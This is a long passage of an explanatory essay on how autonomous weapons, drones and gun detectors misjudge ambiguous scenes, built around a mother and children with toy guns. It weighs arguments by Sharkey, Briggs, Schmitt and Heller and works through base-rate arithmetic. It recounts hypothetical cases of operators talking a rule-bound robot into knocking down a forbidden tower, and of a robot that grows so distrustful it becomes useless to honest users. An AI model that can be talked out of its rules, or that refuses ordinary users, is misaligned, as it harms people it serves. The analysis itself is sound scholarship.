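# How robots and drones misread ambiguous human behaviour: children with toy guns and the limits of judging by appearance

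## The toy-gun case and how a machine comes to see a threat

Automated threat recognition uses cameras, other sensors and software to pick out people who may be about to do harm. Schools use it to look for guns in corridors, and armies use it to look for targets. The software relies on appearance, such as the outline of an object, a person's posture or the direction in which they are running. Guards, police officers and soldiers also rely largely on appearance and, like the software, can mistake a harmless person for a dangerous one. The standard example is a child with a toy gun, who is very unlikely to mean harm but is holding something designed to look like a weapon.

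The best-known version of the toy-gun case comes from *Losing Humanity*, a report in which the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban autonomous weapons pre-emptively. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. In the example, a frightened mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier can recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but a machine may register one person running towards it and two armed people. A footnote credits the example to a chapter that Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello published the same year. The scene is hypothetical, and nobody staged it or tested a machine on it.

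The children are the more obvious source of error, but the mother is more interesting. She carries nothing, yet her run is a look-alike, a harmless object or act that resembles a threatening one, just as the toys are. It is also the best available evidence that no attack is under way. Her run and her shout are context cues, which are things beyond the object itself that bear on its meaning, such as place, play, age, speech or other people's reactions. A machine that counts the run as an approach and discards the shout treats the strongest sign of harmlessness as a third threat.

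Toy guns are also common. *The Militarization of Toys* (Rey Pinto, 2025) reports that companies sell billions of dollars' worth of war toys, military action figures and toy guns worldwide every year. A camera that watches streets or playgrounds for long enough will film some of these toys.

In an older version of the toy-gun case, the child holds an ice cream. Noel Sharkey, then professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, used it in 2008 to answer a US Navy document proposing that machines target only other machines and leave the targeting of people to humans. He objected that a robot could not aim at a weapon without aiming at the person using it, and could not tell weapons from other things. In his example, a robot in an urban war zone shoots a girl who points her ice cream at it because she wants to share. Part of his objection is now out of date,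 since software that marks guns in camera images is an ordinary commercial product. But the girl's gesture is still a good test, because a person offering an ice cream and a person aiming a pistol both stretch out an arm towards the viewer with something in their hand.

The roboticist Michele Colledanchise moved the problem from war to policing in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021). In his example, people are playing airsoft in an abandoned building, shooting plastic pellets at one another from replica guns. A bystander calls the police about trespassers, and an officer sends in a reconnaissance drone ahead of any human colleague. The drone searches the building until its camera picks up a woman shooting at a man with a rifle, then fires its Taser at her.

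Colledanchise lists this case among "unintentional physical attacks", a type of what he calls accidental threats, in which a person causes dangerous robot behaviour "without awareness". He wants to separate such cases from sabotage, as when criminals keep moving cardboard boxes into a delivery robot's path until it detours into an alley where they can steal it. The distinction is sound, because nobody in the airsoft game attacks the drone or tries to fool it. But the category is a little unfair to the woman, because his accidental threats also include mistakes such as bugs in code and misspelled requests, and she made no mistake. She was playing a game, and the police sent an armed drone that mistook it for a gunfight. He adds that people also misread such apparent threats, and points to real police shootings.

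### From camera to trigger in five steps

A machine goes from the mother's scene to a shot in five steps. A sensor records the scene, software labels the objects in it, another process attributes intentions to the people, a policy rule links that judgement to a response, and the machine acts. An early mistake carries through to the end unless a later step catches it.

The mother's shout is lost at the sensor step unless the machine has a microphone. Some machines do have one. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) describes a dog-shaped robot, comparable to Boston Dynamics' Spot, with cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers. But the shout helps only if software turns the sound into words and connects them with the children. A machine in the air gets less information. Discover's *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* (2010) describes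 an operation in which the crew of an American Reaper drone saw on their screen four human shapes against a tarp, some 7,500 miles away, at two in the morning local time.

*Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey, 2012) reviewed the sensors that robots carry, from cameras and infrared to sonar and lasers, and concluded that they might establish that something was a human, or at least an animal, but not much else. This conclusion does not separate what sensors record from how software interprets it. The software has improved a great deal since 2012, but no improvement will let it recover a shout that the sensors did not record.

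At the labelling step, a detector, which is software that marks objects of a given kind in an image, labels the things in the children's hands and gives each label a confidence score. The score looks like the probability that the label is right, but it is not by itself that probability. To show the difference, Colledanchise imagined an arsonist who deceives a surveillance robot by replacing a building's fire extinguishers with printed pictures of them. He ran an image of such a printout through Google's object-recognition service, and the top label was "fire extinguisher" at 94%, ahead of "orange" at 87% and "cylinder" at 80%. The label correctly describes what the printout shows, but it is useless to anyone who needs to put out a fire. A well-made toy gun can get a high score for "gun" in the same way, and the score then mostly reflects how closely the toy resembles a real gun.

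The list of available labels matters as much as the scores. If a detector's makers gave it "person" and "gun" but neither "child" nor "toy", it will label the mother's scene as two armed people, however good the camera is. The cognitive scientist Colin Allen described a cruder case to Discover. He said automatic guns in the demilitarized zone could target and fire without a human decision, and could not distinguish a child who strayed into the area from an adult. The guns were safe only if everyone knew to stay out of the area, which a child may not know.

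Names can also mislead the people who read them. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) revives a complaint by Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, about researchers who name parts of their programs after what they hope the parts do. He suggested replacing a name like "UNDERSTAND" with "G0034" and seeing whether it was still easy to argue that the program understood anything. An output called "armed threat" deserves the same test. The software has found a patch of image that resembles the gun pictures in its training data.

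A system raises an alarm or acts only when a score or probability rises above a set level, called the threshold. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms, in which the system judges a harmless person or object to be a threat, while raising it causes more misses, in which the system judges a real threat to be harmless. Adjusting the threshold does little for children with toy guns, because if a toy and a real pistol get the same score, any threshold low enough to flag the pistol will also flag the toy.

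Attribution of intention means inferring what a person means to do from what they do in front of the camera. Many systems lack this step. A plain gun detector raises an alarm whenever it labels an object a gun, which in effect treats anyone holding a gun as meaning harm. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air until it picks up a radar signal, also lacks this step. It checks the signal against a database and attacks the radar if the signal is not a friendly one. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* points out that this procedure would treat a radar on a school roof in the same way as one belonging to an air-defence battery.

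Sharkey held that telling insurgents from civilians requires a theory of mind, by which he meant understanding other people's intentions and predicting what they are likely to do in a given situation. The Reaper operation shows how this can work in practice. No coalition soldiers were reported on the hill, the crew agreed that the four shapes were insurgents, and their commander, Colonel David Sullivan, ordered the countdown to a missile launch. Then he noticed that two of the men were doing sit-ups and push-ups. He told Discover that he had been watching small Taliban units for years and that this detail made him hesitate. Everyone in the room could have seen the exercises on the screen, but the crew had agreed without taking them into account. The episode is therefore evidence that people overlook context as well as use it.

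A policy rule is an instruction that ties a judgement to an action. If a robot mistakes the children's toy guns for real ones, it will call the police under the rule "if armed, call the police" but shoot at the children under "if armed, fire". In war the rule must also respect the law of war's principle of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians unless and while they take a direct part in fighting. Sharkey imagined giving a robot the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot". This is easy to write but useless without a definition of "civilian" that a computer can apply, and the treaties do not supply one. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and adds that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian.

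That last clause would protect the mother and her children, as long as the machine still had some uncertainty on record when it applied the rule. A bare label of "armed" records none. Colledanchise describes early planning methods that discarded uncertainty by design. The software worked out the most likely state of affairs and then acted as if it were certain, with no provision for actions that would reduce the uncertainty. If a robot built this way rated "gun" slightly more likely than "toy", it would treat the object as a gun and would not move to get a better view.

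Even when every earlier judgement was right, the machine can still go wrong at the last step, when it acts. The US Army sent three armed ground robots called SWORDS to Iraq in 2007 but apparently never used them in action. One explanation, which Sharkey attributes to an Army official, is that the gun had started to move when it should not have.

More often, the action step determines how much harm an earlier mistake causes. The Reaper's missile needed a ten-minute launch sequence, during which Sullivan noticed the push-ups. Such a delay leaves time for human review, in which a person checks the machine's judgement before anyone acts on it, though Sharkey notes that drone operators sometimes have very little time to veto an attack. Mistakes are harder to repair after the robot has acted. Colledanchise's proposed remedies for a robot that has gone wrong all assume that somebody can undo its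 actions, but nobody can undo a shot. Cutting the power is not always safe either, for example when a drone is above a crowd.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed a different kind of safeguard, a "guilt" variable that increases with each perceived ethical violation. When it reaches a set maximum, the robot stops firing. According to *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, the robot relies on people to report the violations. In the mother's scene, the variable would increase only after someone told the robot what it had done.

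Gentler actions do less harm when the judgement is wrong. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), participants played a school shooter in a simulation while robots tried to delay or distract them. A robot that approached aggressively with lights and smoke cut the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robot. Every participant played the shooter, so the study did not test how a robot would identify one in a real corridor. If it mistook a boy with a water pistol for a shooter, the lights and smoke would frighten him badly but harm him much less than a bullet would.

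### Wrong object, wrong status, wrong meaning

These cases involve three different errors, though people tend to call them all misidentification. A remedy for one error may do nothing for another.

Sometimes the software mislabels an object, such as a packet of crisps or an ice cream, as a pistol. A sharper image, a second camera angle or more training pictures of snacks can help. A person who looks at the frame for a few seconds will often spot the mistake.

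A toy gun has a barrel, a grip and a trigger but cannot kill anyone, so software can identify the kind of object correctly and still misjudge whether it is dangerous. A sharper image may help if the toy has a bright plastic tip, but may make matters worse if the toy is a careful replica, because the maker copied the extra detail from a real gun. The evidence that settles the question usually comes from the surroundings, such as the playground, the laughter or the mother. But people can fake appearances on purpose, as the printed fire extinguisher shows. If a system treats play as proof of harmlessness, an attacker could stage some play and the system would miss the threat.

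The third error is to identify an object correctly but misjudge what it means. Sharkey mentions children who are forced to carry empty rifles. The rifles are real, so a detector that marks them is correct, as is a classifier that labels the person holding one a child. Attacking the child would still be wrong, and better rifle recognition would not prevent it. The radar on the school roof is another example, because the Harpy was built to find radars and correctly finds this one.

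Real scenes mix these errors. The airsoft player is holding a replica (a matter of status) and shooting at a man who has agreed to it (a matter of meaning). If the drone's software had correctly marked her rifle as a replica, the Taser might not have been used. The same correction would help the mother less, because she has no gun. Even if a machine correctly labelled both toys, a stranger would still be running at it and shouting.

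## Arguments from imagined cases: can intentions be read from appearance?

No detector can mark what the mother means to do when she runs and shouts. Guarini and Bello, to whom Human Rights Watch credited the scene, thought robots would fail at exactly this point. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Where fighters wear no uniform, telling them from civilians means telling threatening behaviour from harmless behaviour.
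2. Telling threatening from harmless behaviour requires reliable attribution of intention.
3. People attribute intentions partly by recognising emotions. Someone running in fear probably wants something different from someone running in anger.
4. People predict what others will feel and do partly from their own feelings, and a robot has no feelings to predict from.
5. So a robot will be very bad at telling fighters from civilians.

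Premise 4 is the weak one. A robot cannot predict people from its own feelings, but the conclusion follows only if there is no other way to predict them. Guarini and Bello did not quite claim that there is none. In a passage that Kevin Jon Heller quotes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), they describe the robot at a disadvantage as one "without representation of or the ability to recognize" emotional states, and a machine could represent fear without feeling any. Human Rights Watch went further, claiming that understanding a person's emotional state "can only be done if the soldier has emotions".

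Philosophers of mind disagree about whether people understand one another by simulation (imagining themselves in the other person's place) or by theory (applying what they know about how people behave). Theory alone is enough in some cases. A shepherd who has watched many flocks can tell which way one will bolt when a dog appears, without asking himself how he would feel about the dog. Simulation also goes wrong when two people differ. A soldier who would run towards an armed stranger only if he meant to attack will misread the mother if he goes by his own feelings. Prediction therefore needs a good model of people, and shared feeling is one way to get it. We would need tests to find out whether any machine has a good enough model.

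Premise 3 has a different problem, because recognising an emotion is seldom enough to identify an intention. Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, accepts that a machine might recognise the mother's fear as well as a soldier would, but he expects the soldier to be better at understanding that she dreads a terrible misunderstanding. A woman fleeing from somebody behind her would also look frightened, and so might an attacker who expected to die. To choose between these explanations, an observer has to work out what she is afraid of by connecting her expression with the children, the toys and the soldier, which is harder than recognising fear in her face.

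Emotion might still restrain a person from shooting after they have understood the scene. Human Rights Watch also argued this, writing that autonomous weapons would lack human qualities that act as legal and non-legal checks on killing civilians. Michael Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, replied that emotions can also "unleash the basest of instincts", and pointed to Rwanda, the Balkans, Darfur and Afghanistan. He has a point, but this exchange no longer concerns the toy guns. A soldier who massacres villagers has usually recognised them as villagers. Compassion might stop him, but it would not help a frightened colleague see that a rifle was plastic.

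### Sharkey's three missing components

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, based his argument on what robots of the time could not do. He argued that to respect the principle of distinction, a robot needs adequate senses, a definition of "civilian" that can be programmed, and the common sense to apply it on a battlefield. Robots had none of these, and he saw no evidence that they would ever match soldiers, so he concluded that nobody could rely on them to choose human targets. The argument is valid and its premises were reasonable in 2012, but some have held up better than others since then.

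Sharkey's claim about machines' senses has held up least well. He granted that laboratory systems could recognise faces in still pictures, but doubted that they would cope with moving targets or a view from the air. He noted that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets, which still works because better software does not let a camera see through cloth. He thought machines might move towards limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, "within the next fifty years", but it took closer to ten. Heller cites a system from the Chinese company Malong Technologies that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about the same as people. That is relevant to recognising uniforms, though product photographs are an easy test.

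Sharkey's claim about definitions is now partly out of date. He compared a program to a knitting pattern, in which somebody has to spell out every step, and the law of war gives no such steps for identifying a civilian. Machine learning has removed the need for them. Developers show the software labelled examples and it finds regularities in them, which is how it learned to recognise guns without anyone writing down what a gun looks like.

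But somebody has to label the examples, and that person now faces the difficulty that Sharkey attributed to the programmer. Suppose two photographs each show a man with a rifle beside a road, and one man is guarding his sheep while the other is waiting for a convoy. The photographs may show no relevant difference, because the facts that decide the labels lie outside the frame. Software trained on such pairs will learn whatever happens to correlate with the labels, such as beards or a make of truck. Whether a man may legally be attacked can also change within an afternoon, since a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting.

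He was bolder about common sense. He suspected that human-level discrimination, with adequate common sense and awareness of the battlefield, "may be computationally intractable", meaning that no feasible amount of computing would produce it. He allowed in a footnote that "some black swan event" might change his mind. Something like this has happened with vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. They can explain why a mother might shout at children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier, which is a good part of what he said was missing. His opponents did not foresee this either. As late as 2023, Heller wrote that giving a machine common sense would probably require artificial general intelligence, which he thought was decades away.

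Only measurement can settle how reliable such models are, but one part of the old claim holds whatever the measurements show. Awareness of a battlefield includes knowing who lives in the house on the corner and what happened there that morning. A soldier who has patrolled the street for a month may know this, but a machine that arrived a minute ago will lack the information, however well it reasons, unless someone has supplied it.

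Sharkey argued from an absence of evidence, so this part of his case for a ban weakens whenever evidence turns up. Better perception would not weaken his argument about accountability. He wrote that a robot cannot be held to account, and that blame for its mistakes could fall on the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who chose to deploy it.

### A perfect conscience with bad information

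Sharkey also complained that Arkin's software for governing a robot's conduct was a back end, meaning that it depended entirely on facts supplied by other systems that nobody had yet built, and by itself could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank" apart. Gordon Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, from the same year, made a similar argument that does not depend on the state of technology. Suppose a robot has a perfect moral reasoner, a component that always gives the right answer to a well-posed moral problem. Something else has to pose the problem, by turning raw perception into statements such as "that soldier is surrendering". If the statement is false, the robot will act wrongly, so perfect moral reasoning is not enough for moral behaviour.

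Put like this, the argument is hard to dispute. What Briggs adds is a demonstration of how easily the false statement gets in, even when the moral problem is almost childishly simple. He imagines a robot in a room with several towers of soda cans in different colours. It has one moral rule, which is never to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is absent, and the operator owns the rest. The operator is also a villain who wants the red tower down. (Briggs remarks in a footnote that realistic experiments with robots using lethal force on people are "a bit tricky" to arrange.)

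The first robot, M1, refuses a direct order to knock down the red tower of cans. The operator then steers it to face the tower and tells it to go straight, and it knocks the tower down. M1 had no rule that driving into a tower destroys it. The designer can add that rule, but then has to consider cases such as a red tower hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower that will topple onto the red one.

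This is a version of the frame problem in AI, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without working through all of them. Briggs illustrates it with three robots imagined by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The first misses an obvious consequence of what it does, the second is too busy deriving irrelevant consequences to act, and the third is too busy listing the consequences it has decided to ignore. A military robot with the same problem might still be calculating the millions of ways its own side could be misusing it while the enemy attacks.

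Briggs next lets the operator talk to the robot. The new version, GI-1 (for "gullible idiot"), accepts whatever it is told. When the operator says that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, it knocks the tower down. GI-2 can test its own sensors and relies on them over anything it is told, so this trick fails. The operator then says that the tower's owner gave it to him just before the experiment. GI-2 has no sensor for ownership, so it knocks the tower down.

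The last version, GI/PS-1, is part gullible idiot and part "paranoid skeptic". It believes the operator until he orders something unethical, then believes nothing he says. The villain gives up, but ordinary users find that the robot keeps becoming useless. One user forgets which tower is which, gives a forbidden order by mistake and cannot explain the error because the robot no longer believes anything the user says.

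GI-1 would believe the mother if she shouted that the guns were toys, but it would also believe a gunman who said so. GI-2 ranks its camera above what people say, which protects it from liars, but because the camera reports guns, it would also disregard the mother, the one person who knows the truth. This is troubling because trusting instruments above hearsay sounds like good engineering. GI/PS-1 would do no better. The sight of a levelled gun would presumably count as the hostile act that makes it suspicious, so it would no longer believe explanations by the time the mother gave hers.

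Briggs proposes that the robot tell a villain from a muddled user by asking whether the operator knows the rule, knows that the order will bring the tower down, and wants to go ahead anyway. A robot that replied "but if I go straight, I will knock down the red tower" would give an honest operator the chance to apologise. Briggs admits that this is circular, because the robot would be judging whether someone is trustworthy by listening to more of what that person says. Briggs does not claim to have a full solution.

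The soda cans are an easier case than the toy guns in one respect, because a robot that is unsure about a tower can refuse to act and nothing will fall over. Near a soldier, refusing to act is safe only if the guns are toys, since if they are real the soldier may die before the machine acts.

### A machine that can afford to wait

Arkin answers that soldiers shoot in doubtful cases partly because waiting might kill them. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the doubt is resolved, risking only its own destruction. Heller makes the same argument about fake surrenders, writing that an autonomous weapon has no instinct for self-preservation and so "would almost certainly wait longer" and gather more information before opening fire.

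This is a better reply than promising sharper cameras, because it makes a mistake about the guns less harmful and does not assume that the machine will avoid the mistake. But "almost certainly" is too strong. Sharkey quotes Gordon Johnson, a former head of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said that robots do not get hungry, are not afraid and do not forget their orders. Sharkey answers that all of this is also true of a landmine and of his washing machine. A landmine explodes without waiting even though it feels no fear. Removing fear eliminates one cause of early shooting, but a designer still has to make the robot wait, and an army that has paid a great deal for a robot may prefer that it shoot first.

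The argument also assumes that the robot is on its own. In the toy-gun scene the children are playing near a soldier. If the robot is there to guard him, it doesn't matter that the robot has no instinct for self-preservation, because the soldier bears the risk of the delay. Waiting also helps only if the next few seconds bring something the machine can interpret. In Afghanistan, the delay from Colonel Sullivan's ten-minute launch sequence saved four men because two of them were doing push-ups and he knew what that meant.

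### Schmitt's reply to Human Rights Watch

Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, wrote his article within months of *Losing Humanity*. In the passage about the toy guns, *Losing Humanity* claims that the weapons would lack the "human qualities necessary to assess an individual's intentions". Schmitt answers this claim, among others. His reply to it is general, using aircraft and warships as examples, and does not mention the mother and her children.

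He first points out that armed forces already attack without reading anyone's emotions. Pilots routinely fire at aircraft beyond visual range, and the US Navy's Phoenix missile could travel more than 100 nautical miles. Nobody seriously argues that such weapons are unlawful in themselves. He is right, and these examples refute any claim that every lawful attack requires insight into the target's mind. But they have little bearing on the toy-gun case, in which the people are close enough to hear and the decisive evidence is a shout.

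Schmitt then argues that human judgement can be less reliable than instruments, and gives two examples. In 1994 American F-15 pilots made a close visual pass over two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The official investigation suggested that stress contributed, along with "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort data to fit the scenario they expect.

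The Vincennes case is more damaging to Human Rights Watch's argument, because the machine had the right information and the people overrode it. It is less clear what the case implies for the children, because an instrument can measure an aircraft's altitude but not whether a child is playing. Schmitt also picked both cases because people failed in them. They prove that having a human in charge doesn't guarantee the right decision, which was all he needed, but we can't infer from them how often pilots fail, just as we can't infer from the toy-gun example how often robots would.

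Schmitt's most useful contribution is a sketch of how a machine might handle uncertainty. Sensors could recognise that a potential target was a child, which would greatly lower the probability that the target was a fighter. They could also recognise that the target was carrying a weapon, which would raise that probability. Schmitt calls these examples "overly simplistic" and presents them separately, but a child with a toy gun would trigger both cues. Whether the machine shoots then depends on how heavily the designer has weighted each cue and how much uncertainty is required to stop it from shooting.

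Although Schmitt opposed a ban, he conceded that some autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves. A weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters may still be lawful, he argued, because it could be used against tanks in an empty desert. But a weapon designed to attack people in cities must be able to make that distinction, and is unlawful if it cannot. A machine that regularly shot at children with toy guns would presumably fall under this prohibition.

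Schmitt's argument about timing has dated. He called a ban premature because "no such weapons have even left the drawing board". A decade later, Heller reported that weapons with a fully autonomous mode had been used offensively in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, although it was often unclear whether anyone had switched that mode on.

### Heller and the idealised soldier

Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, does address the mother and her children directly, and his treatment is the most careful in this debate. He first disputes Guarini and Bello's second premise, that an observer has to read intentions. He says that whether an attack is lawful often does not depend on what the target intends. A soldier may attack an enemy in uniform even if the enemy is asleep, and a civilian who fires at troops or carries ammunition to the front line loses protection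 whatever his motives. Surrender also depends on what a combatant does, not on what he privately wants. In such cases a machine only has to recognise clothes or actions.

Heller then goes through the toy-gun scene in stages. If the guns are recognisably toys, he argues, intention is again irrelevant. He quotes Marco Sassóli, another international lawyer, who observed that a soldier could not fire at children with obvious toy pistols even if they were screaming with hatred and wanted to kill him. The robot then only has to tell a toy from a gun, the sort of task Heller thinks machines are particularly good at. He cites PatScan, a commercial threat detector from Patriot One, which can recognise some types of weapon, such as semi-automatic assault rifles, with nearly 95% certainty.

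That evidence does not show whether the system can tell a toy from a real gun, because a good replica also looks like an assault rifle. The figure would be relevant to the toy-gun case only if the testers had included toys and counted how often the system mistook them for real guns. It is also unclear whether "95% certainty" means being right 95 times in 100, since it may be a confidence score.

Heller next supposes that the toys are perfect copies, and he expects that neither people nor machines could then tell them from real guns. The mother's words become the best evidence. If she shouts a sentence such as "put your toys down", the machine needs only to interpret it, and if she shouts in a language the soldier does not speak, the machine has the advantage. An American soldier in an Afghan village might hear only screaming where a translating machine would detect the word "toys". This is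 a strong argument that human observers do not always understand more of a scene than machines do. It assumes, however, that the machine has a microphone within range and gives weight to what she says, but GI-2 would have ignored her words even though it could interpret them.

In Heller's final version of the case, the guns look real and the mother no longer shouts anything unambiguous, so an observer has to infer from her face and the boys' movements that this is a game. Heller concedes to his opponents that there is "no question" that a human soldier would be better able to recognise the children's actions as play.

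Heller then takes back much of the concession by asking which soldier is making the judgement. To hold his fire, the soldier has to read the mother's look as fear and not anger, see that the children are playing, conclude that they are taking no part in the fighting, and lower his weapon before he shoots in self-defence. Heller imagines a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours, is terrified of dying and recently saw a close friend killed. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are now fifteen. Heller says this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake. He argues that the critics had compared machines with a calm and rational person who does not exist in combat, and that a soldier who is able to make a good judgement may still fail to make one.

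The objection is fair, because *Losing Humanity* compares a soldier at his best, who "could identify with" the mother's fear, with a machine at its worst, which "might see only" a runner and two armed people. But Heller's revision favours the machine. He adds noise, heat and danger, and considers their effects only on the soldier. Gunfire that rattles a recruit will also drown out a microphone, and smoke gets in the way of cameras as well as eyes. He also makes the boys fifteen, which removes a cue that Schmitt's imagined sensors relied on, since a tall fifteen-year-old is hard to tell from a man. And he compares an exhausted present-day soldier with a machine that has some future abilities, such as hearing that "will eventually be" far more sensitive than a person's.

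Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of comparing a machine with a soldier. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, two critics whom Heller quotes, say that a lawful weapon is usually expected to do at least as well as "a competent and conscientious human soldier". That is a standard of conduct, and it can be a sound one even if many people fall short of it. The law works in a similar way. As Schmitt explains, an attack is forbidden when the doubt would make a *reasonable* attacker hesitate. A panicking recruit is not the measure of what is reasonable. But if the aim is for fewer children to be killed, the average soldier matters more than the conscientious one, because the average soldier is the one the machine would replace. Heller is right about that comparison, though his opponents are also right that doing better than a terrified recruit is a low bar for a weapon whose designers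 were under no such pressure.

Heller's reply to critics who object to a machine deciding to kill creates a further difficulty for him. He insists that the machine decides nothing and merely follows its programming: "When an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, a human has decided to kill." If so, the decision still depends on a fallible human, the designer who chooses the training pictures, the cues and the threshold. The designer works in an office, rested and with nobody shooting at him, which is a large advantage. But he has never seen this street or this mother, and if he forgets about toy guns, every copy of the machine will have the same flaw, whereas a recruit's panic affects only that recruit's decisions.

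Much of Heller's case also depends on the setting being a war. Human Rights Watch wrote *Losing Humanity* about armed conflict, but in 2025 it restated its objections and extended them to policing. Heller's most effective reply, that the law often lets a soldier attack on sight of a uniform, does not apply there, because the police have no uniformed enemy whom they may shoot on sight. They may generally use lethal force only against someone who poses a serious and immediate danger, so they have to judge what the person in front of them is about to do. Heller could treat cases that require this judgement as exceptions in war, but they are ordinary in policing. The woman playing airsoft, whom Colledanchise's drone shot with a Taser, wore no uniform that could have settled whether she was a legitimate target.

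### How far a story can go

An imagined case can refute a claim that something never happens or never matters. The case of the mother and her children refutes the claim that a machine needs only good object recognition to respect the principle of distinction. The scene only has to be possible, and Heller, who has every reason to resist, agrees that it is. His example of an exhausted recruit refutes the claim that putting a human in charge guarantees a humane decision. Briggs used only imaginary soda cans to show that good moral rules do not guarantee good behaviour.

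Neither story shows how often the failure would occur. *Losing Humanity* has the soldier hold his fire and Heller has him shoot, and each outcome follows from the choice of who holds the rifle. Finding out whether people or machines do better would require showing both the same scenes, some with toy guns and some with real ones, and counting the mistakes. Heller appeals to decades of psychological research on human error, which is the right kind of evidence for the human side of the comparison. The machine side requires tests of machines on look-alikes, and Heller's 95% figure does not come from such a test.

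Readers are told at the start that the guns are toys, so they can see that holding fire is right, but the soldier has not been told. Suppose the woman runs and shouts in the same way and the boys wave what look like the same guns, but the guns are real. In this version, the soldier who holds his fire is killed, and the crude machine that counted two armed people is correct. Since the two versions look the same to the soldier, he has to follow one policy for both. Which policy is better depends on how often each version occurs and how bad each mistake would be, and neither can be learned from more detail about the mother's face.

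## What probability and written rules say about acting in doubt

The base rate is the share of cases a system encounters that are real threats. Anyone who writes a rule for soldiers, police officers or machines makes assumptions about this rate and about how much harm each kind of mistake does, even if the rule contains no numbers.

### One real gun in ten thousand sightings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector examines a million gun-like sightings and that one in every 10,000 is a real gun. It flags 95% of the real guns and 1% of the harmless objects. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 real guns and misses five, and it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless objects. Of its 10,094 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 0.9%.

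The detector is working as advertised, but harmless objects are so much more common than guns that the 1% it mistakes for guns far outnumber the 95% of guns it detects. If the same detector watched a street during a firefight, where perhaps one gun-like sighting in ten was a real gun, about 91% of its alarms would be correct. The manufacturer therefore can't tell a customer how far to trust an alarm without knowing where the camera will be. It can also be hard to choose the right base rate. The mother's children are in a war zone, where many people carry rifles, but they are also children at play, and very few children at play carry rifles.

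A second look can make alarms much more reliable. Suppose the system raises an alarm only if it flags the object on both of two looks, and that the looks are independent, meaning that once we know what the object is, the first result doesn't help us predict the second. The second look flags about 90 of the 95 real guns again, but only about 100 of the 9,999 harmless objects, so about 47% of the alarms are correct. Requiring a third independent flag would raise this to nearly 99%, but the system would then miss 14 of the 100 guns, compared with five with one look.

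Independence is a strong assumption. If a system misclassifies a toy because of its shape, it will probably do so again a second later with the same camera. In the extreme case, every object that triggers an alarm on the first look also triggers one on the second, and the proportion of correct alarms stays at 0.9%. Even if only half of the false alarms recur, the proportion rises to 1.8%. Ten frames from one camera may provide little more information than one frame, while a microphone or a person at the door may add a lot.

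### Why a perfect replica defeats a better look

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change a judgement. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the threat is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the threat is not real. For the invented detector's alarm, it is 0.95 / 0.01, or 95. We multiply the odds before the evidence by this ratio to get the odds after it. The odds of a real gun start at 1 to 9,999, so one alarm makes them 95 to 9,999, which is again a probability of 0.9%. A second independent alarm multiplies the odds by 95 again, making them 9,025 to 9,999, or a probability of 47%.

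Suppose a toy looks exactly like a real gun. The detector flags 95% of such toys and 95% of guns, so the ratio is 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, and an alarm doesn't change the odds that the object is a gun rather than such a toy. More looks with the same camera don't help, and neither does a better camera if the two really look identical.

The detector's advertised figures can hide this problem. Suppose that one in every hundred harmless objects in the example is a perfect replica of a gun. The detector flags about 9,500 of these replicas, which make up nearly all of its 9,999 false alarms, and it hardly ever flags other harmless objects. Its makers could truthfully report a false-alarm rate of 1% even though it flags almost every toy gun it sees. If the detector checked each flagged object again, it would clear the few umbrellas and phones but flag the replicas as often as real guns. Only about 1%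 of the objects flagged twice would be real guns.

Only context cues can separate a perfect replica from a gun. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that bystanders flee from 60% of real guns but from only 0.1% of harmless objects that set off an alarm. Fleeing is then 600 times as likely with a real gun, so seeing it raises the probability of a real gun from 0.9% to about 85%. If other children are laughing near half of these harmless objects but near only 1% of real guns, laughter is 50 times as likely with a harmless object, and hearing it lowers the probability of a real gun from 0.9% to about 0.02%.

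These ratios depend on how much detail the machine includes when it describes what it sees. It could accurately describe the mother as "a person running towards the soldier", which may be more common in attacks than in games, so it counts against her. It could also accurately describe her as "a woman running after two children and shouting at them to put their toys down", which would be very rare in an attack, so it counts strongly in her favour.

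A designer also cannot simply multiply the ratios of separate cues, because the weight of one cue can depend on another. A rifle shape is much weaker evidence of a fighter when an eight-year-old holds it than when a man does, because so many of the rifles that eight-year-olds hold are toys. Schmitt's imagined sensors treat "child" and "weapon" as separate cues. A machine that learned the weight of "weapon" from adults and applied it to children would overestimate the danger.

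### How sure is sure enough

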